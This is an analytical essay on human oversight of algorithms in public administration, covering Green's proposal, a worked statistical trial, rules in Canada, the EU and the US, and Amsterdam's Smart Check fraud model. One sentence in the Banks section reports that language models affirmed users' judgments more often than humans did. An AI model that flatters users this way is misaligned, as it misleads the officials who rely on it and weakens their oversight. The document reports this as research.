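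A 2020 study of self-driving cars by Edmond Awad and colleagues fits Elish's account better. When a human and an automated system shared control of a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the automated system. This result may not hold for a caseworker and a benefits algorithm, because a crash happens in seconds and a driver's duty to brake is familiar.

These experiments did not ask people to divide blame among an official, her agency and a vendor. Researchers could test this by describing the same wrongful benefit refusal to everyone and telling only half of them that agency policy gives the caseworker the final decision. Participants would divide 100 points of blame among the caseworker, the agency's director and the vendor. If the director received 50 points without the policy and 30 with it, the policy would have protected him from some of the blame. Telling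 some participants that the caseworker had three minutes per file would show whether people already judge staff by something like Green's standard.

### Judging a case on its own merits

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends human involvement by appealing to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A statistical model has to generalise. With more data it can compare a person with a narrower group, but it still treats them as a member of that group. A human can recognise relevant facts about the person's case that nobody thought to include in the model.

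This objection applies even to an accurate algorithm. Suppose a woman misses the deadline to renew her benefit because she was caring for her dying father. The software correctly records that she was late and recommends stopping her payments. An official with power to excuse lateness could ask what happened and decide that this would be unjust. Corrêa and colleagues give a similar example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that he has a learning disability or difficulties at home, and extends his deadlines.

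Individual justice can conflict with equal treatment. Another claimant with an equally good reason might explain it badly, or meet a less sympathetic official, and lose his benefit. This is the old tension between rules and discretion, and Binns does not claim that individual justice should always take priority.

Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that humans are not reliably more accurate than machines and cannot always give a true account of their own reasons. People also shape a machine's decisions by choosing its data and its goal, so the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than such a right implies. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that respects due process, privacy and equality.

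Binns and Huq disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Calculating a pension from a complete record of contributions requires little judgment, so an accurate system with a good way to correct its data may serve people better than a human would. To decide whether to excuse a missed deadline, the agency must judge what counts as a good enough reason, and better calibration would not settle that. Green accepts both points and would reserve human judgment for decisions that involve ethics and context.

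A hurried human reviewer provides little of the individual justice that Binns values. With three minutes, a file and a score, she will probably never learn about the dying father. She may also rely on generalisations of her own, as some bail judges seem to have done when they treated defendants without telephone numbers more harshly.

Being heard may matter to the claimant even if it does not change the result. But an interview with an official who cannot change the decision, or has already made up her mind, only gives the impression of a hearing.

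### The jobs a human in the loop can do

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three law professors, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without saying what she is for. They distinguish nine roles, shown here with illustrations from a benefits office:

| Role | What it could mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Corrective | A caseworker changes wrong or biased recommendations |
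| Resilience | A manager stops the system when it malfunctions |
| Justificatory | An official gives reasons for a refusal |
| Dignitary | An official hears the claimant, so that a machine does not decide her case alone |
| Accountability | An official takes legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | An official's presence shows that the agency has done something to protect human values |
| Friction | A required signature slows decisions down |
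| "Warm body" | The agency keeps a job for a person |
| Interface | Staff help claimants deal with the system |

They warn against assuming that adding a human combines the strengths of people and machines. The roles can conflict, and they need different skills and working conditions. A caseworker who fears punishment for a wrong override may follow the score to protect herself, so making her accountable could make her worse at correcting errors. Someone whose signature is meant to slow the process will fail to do so if her manager rewards her for speed.

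Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to name the role a person is meant to play and give her what she needs to perform it. The AI Act does this only in part. Corrêa and colleagues object that it does not directly regulate liability, says too little about how organisations should arrange oversight, and sets no rules on how long oversight must last.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks the usual focus on one person and one system is too narrow. She argues that professional expertise develops through working relationships, so the quality of oversight depends on how a system's users deal with each other, its developers and the people it affects. A convincing score or a fluent written answer may discourage an official from consulting a colleague. Banks cites a finding that leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 per cent more often than humans did. Such affirmation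 could also make officials less willing to accept criticism.

Her essay applies existing research to oversight and does not test the theory, but the theory fits the good results of Colorado's child welfare teams, who discussed reports as a group. Banks's argument also suggests that an unreliable reviewer could help find faults in the system. A caseworker may miss most wrong recommendations but notice that several claimants paid on the last day of the month have the same problem. If the caseworker can tell the developers, they may fix the fault for everyone.

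### What a mandate would have to require

If reviewers do not reduce errors, the case for making them liable is weak, because the threat of punishment has not improved decisions. Requiring them to explain decisions could still be worthwhile. A mandate with that aim would have to require officials to record what they saw, how long they spent on each case and what part the algorithm played. It would also have to name the leader who approved the system and require the vendor to disclose enough for officials to explain the score. The agency or the vendor should pay any compensation.

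Individual treatment remains a good reason for human involvement where the law leaves room for judgment. The mandate would have to let the claimant speak before the decision takes effect, and give the official time to listen and power to act on what she hears. Twenty-minute conversations with 1,000 claimants would take about 333 hours of staff time, compared with 50 hours for three-minute file checks. An agency could limit the conversations to decisions that would take something away from people, but it would still lose some of the savings that made the algorithm attractive.

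Human review can protect people by delaying a decision or requiring contact with them, even if the official never evaluates the algorithm. If Michigan's law had required an official to speak to each claimant before seizing wages, the agency could have learned that many of the people accused through MiDAS had never seen its questionnaire. The mandate would have to specify the contact or the delay, because an official can sign off on a case in a few seconds.

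The power to stop a failing system can also be valuable even when case-by-case review is poor, but someone who sees many results together should hold it. The Robodebt staff who raised concerns could not stop the system. A mandate would have to give staff a way to report patterns of errors, and make a named official responsible for investigating them and suspending the system if necessary.

These duties would give human oversight a purpose that an agency could achieve, and outsiders could check whether it had. But an official who listens to claimants or explains refusals does not make the algorithm accurate, so an agency could not honestly cite her role to answer the objection that the algorithm is often wrong.

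## Making agencies justify an algorithm before they use it

If human review cannot ensure that an algorithm is sound, the agency has to justify using it another way. Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, the agency must first show in a written report that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all, and that staff decide better with it than without it. Green argues that legislators should assume staff cannot oversee the algorithm unless the agency has evidence that they can.

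### Uses that no test could justify

The report starts with what Green calls red lines, which are uses that governments should ban however well the technology works. His examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which critics say violate basic rights. An agency that proposed either would have to stop at this step. By 2022 many US jurisdictions had banned or suspended police use of these tools.

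An agency is unlikely to rule out its own project, so legislators have to decide first which uses to ban, and their bans may be narrow. Sixty-two civil society organisations asked the European Commission to ban several kinds of AI, including biometric mass surveillance, before it proposed its AI Act in 2021. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but it allowed most of the uses the organisations had listed and labelled them high-risk.

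### How much discretion, and how much trust

If no red line rules out the algorithm, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs. Because algorithms work like rules, they suit decisions where the law has already settled what counts, but not those where an official must balance conflicting aims in cases nobody could classify beforehand. Green suggests that machine learning may be appropriate for "pure prediction problems" but not where the official has to weigh the prediction against something else. Choosing which restaurants to inspect first is close to pure prediction, whereas a judge choosing a prison sentence must also consider what the offender deserves.

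The agency then has to show that the algorithm is trustworthy. Green does not mean that staff trust it. He means that it deserves trust, which requires several kinds of evidence:

- Rigorous tests on the task in question show that its predictions are accurate and fair.
- The agency can measure the outcome it wants to predict. Allegheny's tool, for example, predicts whether a court will remove a child, which is not the same as whether someone will harm the child.
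- Outsiders can examine the source code, the training data and the way the developers built the system.

The standard is higher when an algorithm's errors can do more harm. An error rate that is tolerable in a program that sends appointment reminders may be far too high in one that stops people's income.

Green combines discretion and trustworthiness in a two-by-two grid, shown here with a real system in each cell:

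| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is not trustworthy enough** | People make most or all of the decisions. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: Robodebt's income averaging* | People decide without the algorithm. *Example: COMPAS scores in Wisconsin sentencing* |
| **The algorithm is trustworthy enough** | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions, perhaps with a human supervisor. *Example: a Canadian tool that sorts employment insurance claims* | People make most or all of the decisions. The algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Example: the child welfare score in the Colorado trial* |

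Green does not place these systems in the grid, and someone could dispute each placement. In Australia, the law and a claimant's pay records determined what she owed, so the decision required little judgment, but averaging often gave the wrong answer. COMPAS's lack of transparency is enough for it to fail, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin when the court approved its use. Colorado's workers had to make difficult judgments about families, and the score seems to have helped them.

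The Canadian tool appears in the federal government's public register of AI systems, which *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed. The tool looks for employment insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would not change it. That is largely arithmetic, so the tool belongs in the bottom left cell if tests show it is accurate.

The grid has no cutoff for "little" discretion or for sufficient accuracy. Green treats the cells as the ends of two scales and says that the more discretion a decision needs, the more trustworthy the algorithm must be. Two honest agencies could still put the same tool in different cells. An agency that wanted to automate could describe its decisions as routine, so the report should explain what officials weigh when making them, not just assert a category.

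### Testing staff and algorithm together

Three of the four cells allow some use of an algorithm. Unless the algorithm will run alone, Green wants evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions.

He proposes starting with laboratory experiments on lay people, recruited for example through Mechanical Turk. These are quick and cheap, and nobody loses a benefit if the participants decide badly. Developers can use them to learn what mistakes people make and to try remedies, such as asking for a preliminary judgment before showing the score. The developers and the agency would then test the most promising designs on practitioners in a laboratory, to estimate how the algorithm would affect decisions in practice. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggest that it will improve decisions and that staff can perform the oversight expected of them.

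Green wants agencies to keep testing after they adopt an algorithm. They would track when staff override it, for instance to see whether the overrides are harsher toward one racial group than others. They would also check whether staff still feel responsible for their decisions, since automation can weaken that feeling.

Results from lay people could mislead an agency in either direction. A tool they use badly might still help caseworkers, who know more about each case, so these results seem a better reason to discard a confusing screen design than to reject a tool. Green accepts that an agency could test only practitioners, but he thinks it will usually learn more by starting with lay people.

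Even a trial with practitioners can make the algorithm look better than it would in practice if they have half an hour for each case instead of the three minutes they would have in the office. The agency would need to copy the office's pace, targets and paperwork as well as its software.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, proposed a similar requirement while European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Walter wanted a mandatory test of human oversight for every high-risk use of AI, to establish whether people can judge the quality of the algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. In its simplest form, the test would compare the outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Walter argued that the law should limit or prohibit oversight that failed to prevent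 harm, made it worse or introduced new bias.

Walter also wanted the tests to include feedback on past decisions where possible. In an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback helped more people notice the bias and also improved their decisions. Walter cautions that feedback is most promising when the algorithm, task, data source and reviewer all stay the same. A benefits office could tell its caseworkers how appeals ended, but a child welfare office often could not tell a screener whether closing a case was right.

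Walter misreads Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether, when Green would keep it where evidence supports it. Walter proposes comparing overseen decisions with the algorithm alone, to find out whether the human helps. Green mainly wants to know whether the algorithm helps the human, so he proposes comparing assisted staff with unaided staff. An agency needs both comparisons, because staff using an algorithm can do no better than either the algorithm alone or unaided staff.

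### A trial that falls short

Suppose a benefits agency runs such a trial with its own caseworkers. It takes 6,000 old claims for which specialists have established the correct answer, which avoids the selective labels problem. It then randomly divides the claims into three groups, or arms, of 2,000.

| Who decides | Errors in 2,000 claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 360 | 18% |
| The algorithm alone | 280 | 14% |
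| Staff with the algorithm | 340 | 17% |

The vendor could truthfully say that staff made fewer errors with its product. But the gain is one percentage point, and chance alone could have given one group of staff slightly easier claims. The standard error measures how much a difference like this would typically vary if the agency repeated the trial. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, each from n claims, it is:

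√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 18 and 17 per cent and 2,000 claims in each arm, this gives:

√[(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.17 × 0.83) / 2,000] = √(0.2887 / 2,000) ≈ 0.012

The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 3.4-point reduction in the error rate to a 1.4-point increase. The results are compatible with the tool being either useful or harmful, so the agency has not met its burden of proof.

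A bigger trial could settle the question. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual significance level, each arm needs about this many claims:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. For a one-point difference, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2887 / 0.01², or roughly 22,600 claims per arm, more than 11 times as many as the agency tested.

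The real requirement could be higher, because the calculation treats every claim as independent. If 20 caseworkers in each arm handled 100 claims each, a few weak or strong caseworkers could change the result. Even if differences between caseworkers accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in errors, the standard error would rise to about 2.1 points. Recruiting more caseworkers, with fewer claims each, would reduce the problem. Giving both groups of staff the same claims would also help, because neither group could receive easier ones.

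### What the agency should do next

The trial gives the agency no good reason to introduce the assisted procedure. A clearer result is that the algorithm alone did best, beating unaided staff by 4 points and assisted staff by 3. Each difference has a standard error of just over one point, so neither is likely to be due to chance. By Walter's test, the reviewers made the algorithm's decisions worse.

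This does not mean the agency should automate. If the claims depend only on recorded income and contributions, they need little discretion, and under Green's grid the algorithm could make most of the decisions if it is trustworthy enough. Its trustworthiness is doubtful because it gets one claim in seven wrong, and a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent. If the claims depend on whether someone had a good reason for missing a deadline, the agency should leave them to people. The specialists' "correct" answers would then also be open to dispute, which makes the error rates less informative than they seem.

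The agency also needs to know which kinds of error the algorithm reduces. Suppose 90 of the 360 errors that unaided staff made were wrongful refusals, compared with 170 of the algorithm's 280. Automation would then reduce total errors but nearly double the number of people refused money they were entitled to.

These figures would suggest a different procedure, in which the algorithm approves straightforward claims and never refuses anyone, while staff decide the rest without seeing a recommendation. The agency would have to test this procedure too, since the algorithm might approve too many claims and staff would be left with harder ones. It would also need legal advice about any restrictions on solely automated decisions.

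Whatever it decides about the software, the agency has learned that its own staff get 18 per cent of claims wrong. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the current process. The specialists could sort the 360 errors by cause. If many came from one confusing rule about part-time earnings, rewriting the guidance might prevent more errors than either version of the algorithm.

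### What Canada requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is closer to Green's first stage than most existing rules are. It covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into operation. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways of reducing it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page.

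The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect, and people can usually reverse it. Level IV decisions often have permanent effects. In the directive's 2023 version, the duties rise with the level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
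| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Departments can also satisfy the expert review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Canada therefore gives people outside the department the power to refuse a system, but only at the highest level.

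The directive also requires departments to prepare tests of the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, and to train staff to review and oversee the system. It does not require a trial in which those staff use the system. Departments state on the questionnaire whether a system incorporates human oversight, and they can answer yes without knowing how many errors their reviewers catch.

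The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed adding tests for accuracy and requiring departments to record human overrides and use them to identify problems. Those records would show how often staff disagree with a system, but not whether the staff are right. The government's *Progress on AI in government* page says that the final amendments improved testing and monitoring and made senior officials more accountable.

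A published assessment can still miss harms. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort overseas applications for temporary visas by risk, and has published its impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised safeguards and limited impacts, while applicants were using each other's experiences to try to work out how the department made its decisions. Long, uncertain waits were themselves a harm, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit may be unusually dissatisfied, but the department can't weigh the harm of waiting when its questionnaire barely covers it.

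### What the European Union and the United States require

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often the agency will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

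The agency has to send the results to a supervisory authority, but it does not have to wait for approval. It also does not have to include evidence that the people overseeing the algorithm can do their job.

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, data quality, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the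 remaining risk.

The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. It must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. The duty to reflect real-world results comes closer than anything else in the three rules to requiring a test of staff and algorithm together. An agency could reasonably read this duty as including the staff, but it could also run the software on old cases and record only the software's errors.

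Waivers weaken these duties. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it does not apply to Allegheny County's screeners or Detroit's police.

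| | Canada's directive | EU AI Act, Article 27 | US memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test before use | Yes, of the data and model for bias | Not as part of the assessment | Yes, reflecting real-world results |
| Test of staff using the algorithm | Not required | Not required | Not explicitly required |
| Who can refuse | The department's head at level III, ministers at level IV | The agency itself | Officials within the agency |
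| Date for compliance | 24 June 2026 for existing systems | 2 December 2027 for most government systems | 3 April 2026 |

### Compliance in 2026

Both North American deadlines have passed. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada, gives the Canadian date for systems already in use. But compliance is hard to check from outside. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Scassa notes that impact assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)".

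The register does not fill the gap. It lists 409 systems from only 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. Most are for internal use, so many may not need an impact assessment. Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. An outsider therefore can't easily tell which systems lack an assessment they should have, let alone whether anyone has tested the systems' reviewers.

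US agencies report on their high-impact systems mainly through inventories they compile themselves. The public learns little from a box marked "tested" unless the agency also publishes what it tested and what it found.

European agencies do not have to comply with Article 27 yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament gave final approval to the delay on 16 June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

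### Whether the burden of proof is worth its cost

In a trial large enough to detect a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy, the two arms that involve staff would need about 15,000 hours of work, or nearly nine people for a year, if each claim took 20 minutes. A small county could not spare that much staff time, but an agency that decides 500,000 claims a year might, because a one-point gain would prevent 5,000 errors annually.

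A trial needs far fewer claims to detect a large benefit. If assisted staff erred in 14 per cent of claims instead of 18, about 1,300 claims per arm would be enough. A small agency could decide in advance how large a gain would justify buying the software, and run a trial just big enough to detect it. If the vendor promises only a one-point reduction in errors, the agency may have little reason to buy it. Several counties using the same tool could also share a trial, provided their staff work in similar conditions.

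Delay can hurt people too. If Colorado's score really reduced injuries to children by about 30 per cent, some children would have suffered preventable injuries during each year of laboratory tests before its introduction. A live trial like Colorado's gives better evidence than a laboratory test and lets some people benefit sooner, but it exposes others to a tool that may not work. Preliminary laboratory tests help agencies judge whether that risk is acceptable, so they only need to be good enough to rule out serious harm before a limited trial begins.

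Defenders of algorithms can also object that Green demands that agencies justify using software, while nobody demands that they justify relying on unaided staff. A rule that makes human decisions the default can keep a bad system in place merely because it came first. In the invented agency, staff got 18 per cent of claims wrong for years. Angelova and colleagues estimated that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm.

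The objection is strongest when the evidence is weak but favourable. If the benefits agency had no earlier reason to expect either help or harm, a one-point gain would mean about an 80 per cent chance that the algorithm helps staff at least slightly. Someone who cares equally about every error, whoever makes it, might accept those odds and adopt the tool.

There are reasons to require stronger evidence for the algorithm than for unaided staff. Buying it costs money, and an agency that has reorganised its work around software may find it hard to go back. A caseworker's mistakes affect her own claimants, while a software error can affect every caseworker's claimants, as Robodebt's averaging did. These reasons support some extra burden of proof, but not necessarily the conventional 95 per cent standard in every case. An agency could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a tool that only helps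 staff find missing documents than for one that recommends stopping benefits. Green's trial also requires some evidence about staff, since it can't measure the algorithm's contribution without measuring how often they are wrong unaided.

Test results can also go out of date if a vendor retrains the model, the law changes, or staff stop paying attention to the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new impact assessment after significant modifications, but excludes security patches and a simple move to another host. Article 27 leaves the agency to judge whether its assessment is still up to date. Neither approach would catch a gradual change in how staff respond to a system whose code has stayed the same.

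Repeating the full trial after every update would be impractical. The agency could instead mix 200 old claims with known answers into its caseworkers' work each month. At an error rate of 17 per cent, the standard error of one month's result would be about 2.7 points. The agency would therefore notice a jump to 27 per cent almost at once, but it could take a year or more to recognise a rise of one or two points. It could keep the full trial for changes to the model itself, and require the vendor by contract to give notice before making them.

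Self-interest is a harder problem, because the agency preparing the justification usually wants to use the algorithm. It can choose easy test cases, stop the trial when the results look good, or report total errors without saying how many were wrongful refusals. Existing rules offer limited protection against this. Canada's directive allows a department to use a contracted vendor as its expert reviewer, and in the United States, the official who grants a waiver works for the agency that receives it.

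Some of this is fairly easy to prevent. The agency could publish its test plan before the trial, stating how large a gain it requires and which errors it considers worst. It could also have an evaluator with no stake in the product run the trial and release all the results. The evaluator could report that the algorithm gets 14 per cent of claims wrong and refuses too many people, but she could not decide for the public whether that is acceptable. This is why Green does not leave the final decision to the agency or its experts.

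## Putting the justification to public review and approval

In the second stage of Green's proposal, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves. In 2022 he found no such requirement in existing policies. He suggests adapting two American procedures, one for cities and one for state and federal agencies.

### A council vote or a comment period

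The model for cities is the Surveillance Technology Ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A city department that wants to use a surveillance technology must first give the City Council reports on how it would use the technology, what effects the technology would have and what rules would govern it. The department must also publish the reports, and the council discusses them at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal.

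For state and federal agencies, Green proposes something like the notice-and-comment procedure that US federal agencies follow when they write regulations. The agency announces a proposed rule, invites public comments, takes them into account in the final rule, and explains how the rule responds to them. Courts often check whether it did so. If a benefits agency proposed a fraud score and a claimants' group objected that the training data predated a change in the law, the agency would have to answer that objection, and a judge could send the decision back if it did not.

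The two procedures give the public different powers. Cambridge's council can refuse a technology because its members dislike it. Under notice-and-comment, the agency makes the decision and can go ahead even if nearly every commenter objects, provided it follows the law and gives adequate reasons. Notice-and-comment therefore falls short of the outside approval Green says he wants, unless a legislature adds a vote.

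Seattle, Oakland and San Diego have ordinances similar to Cambridge's, while New York City's law requires the police to publish their policies on surveillance tools but doesn't give the council a vote. Green describes how the Cambridge procedure is supposed to work, but not how often the council has refused a technology, how long reviews take or whether departments have found ways to avoid them. Even the number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because a council that approved 20 out of 20 proposals might be approving proposals without scrutiny, or departments might have dropped the ones they expected it to reject.

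### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud score

Amsterdam tested a welfare algorithm far more thoroughly than most governments do, but never asked its elected council to approve it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the case using interviews and the city's code, documents and data.

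When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. She may also have to wait longer for her money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

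In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model scored each application using 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers chose a type of model that is fairly easy to interpret. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

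Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudices that had shaped them. The cases were also unrepresentative. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

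### Four ways to measure fairness

Before the city could test for bias, it had to decide what to measure. These are the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality, as Lighthouse Reports gives them:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
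| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the four measures suggest the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The second measure suggests the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is the product of the first two (for non-Dutch applicants, 53.0 per cent × 33.3 per cent ≈ 17.7 per cent). If the model keeps flagging non-Dutch applicants more often, the third measure can be equal across groups only if its flags on them are wrong less often. The gap in the second measure then widens, and Lighthouse Reports found that this happened when the city corrected the model.

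No test can establish which of these gaps matters most. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that numbers alone cannot show whether a distinction an algorithm makes is justified. An elected council could therefore usefully debate which measure to use. In Amsterdam, officials chose the measure before the city council learned of the project.

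### The welfare recipients who said no

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates.

Officials first presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Its members persuaded them to use fewer variables and to leave out age. But the council still opposed Smart Check, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the idea, because its members feared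 another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

The city carried on, and in May 2022 it tested the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

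The developers then changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among the other cases. This removed most of the gap between nationalities, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

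Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. He also objected to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past. City councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

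### What the pilot found

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in a 2023 pilot (April to July according to the city's register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also wrongly flagged more often than other applicants.

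The city probably got too many flags because it had set the cut-off score too low, as Lighthouse Reports suggests. That is an unsurprising mistake given the high share of suspicious cases in the training data. A higher cut-off could have fixed it, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Smart Check also had more human oversight than most mandates require. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. Staff would receive training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. But the bias against women was visible only when the city added up the results for each group, not in any single file.

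In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. De Koning and others had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract.

### Whether tests, objections or politics stopped Smart Check

Groot Wassink, a politician, decided to stop the project because of the pilot's results. He later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure. The Participation Council had changed the model but could not stop it. Its opposition may have made the project politically riskier to defend, though Groot Wassink's public statements do not establish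 that.

His decision depended on who had to prove what. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. If women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, their rate would be 18.3 per cent. The standard error of the difference would be:

√[(0.15 × 0.85 + 0.183 × 0.817) / 800] ≈ 0.019

On these assumed figures, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.3 points or more between the sexes about eight times in 100. A longer pilot might have shown that some of the measured bias was due to chance. But de Koning himself said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Green's rule requires the agency to prove its case, so this uncertainty is enough reason to stop.

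A council vote before the pilot might not have helped. If councillors had voted in March 2023, they would have had a report showing that the system treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly equally and was more accurate than the caseworkers. They could reasonably have approved it. The live test exposed faults that the earlier tests had missed, so a vote on a written justification needs to be followed by a later one.

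With a veto, the Participation Council would have ended the project in March 2022, sparing applicants the pilot and saving some of the money. But the city might then never have compared its caseworkers' mistakes across groups. Since stopping the pilot, it has returned to relying on those caseworkers and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Councillors could avoid this by voting on the algorithm and the existing process together, with error rates for each.

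### When approval is only reassurance

A council vote could reassure people without protecting them, just as a human reviewer does. It may even reassure them more, because "your elected representatives approved it" is more convincing to a worried resident than "a caseworker will check". If the algorithm then harms people, the agency can blame the council, and councillors can blame the experts who wrote the report.

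Green expects the opposite, arguing that leaders who have had to justify an algorithm in writing will find it harder to blame front-line staff, because the debate will turn to whether the leaders should have adopted it. That is plausible when the report contains specific promises that someone can later compare with the results. But he cites no evidence that councils or public comments sort good algorithms from bad ones, although he demands this kind of evidence from agencies that rely on human reviewers. He acknowledges that strong public participation in governing algorithms "remains an open challenge".

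Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, for example, was last changed in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use. In it, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The entry omits the pilot's results, so a resident who read nothing else would think the city had abandoned a system that worked.

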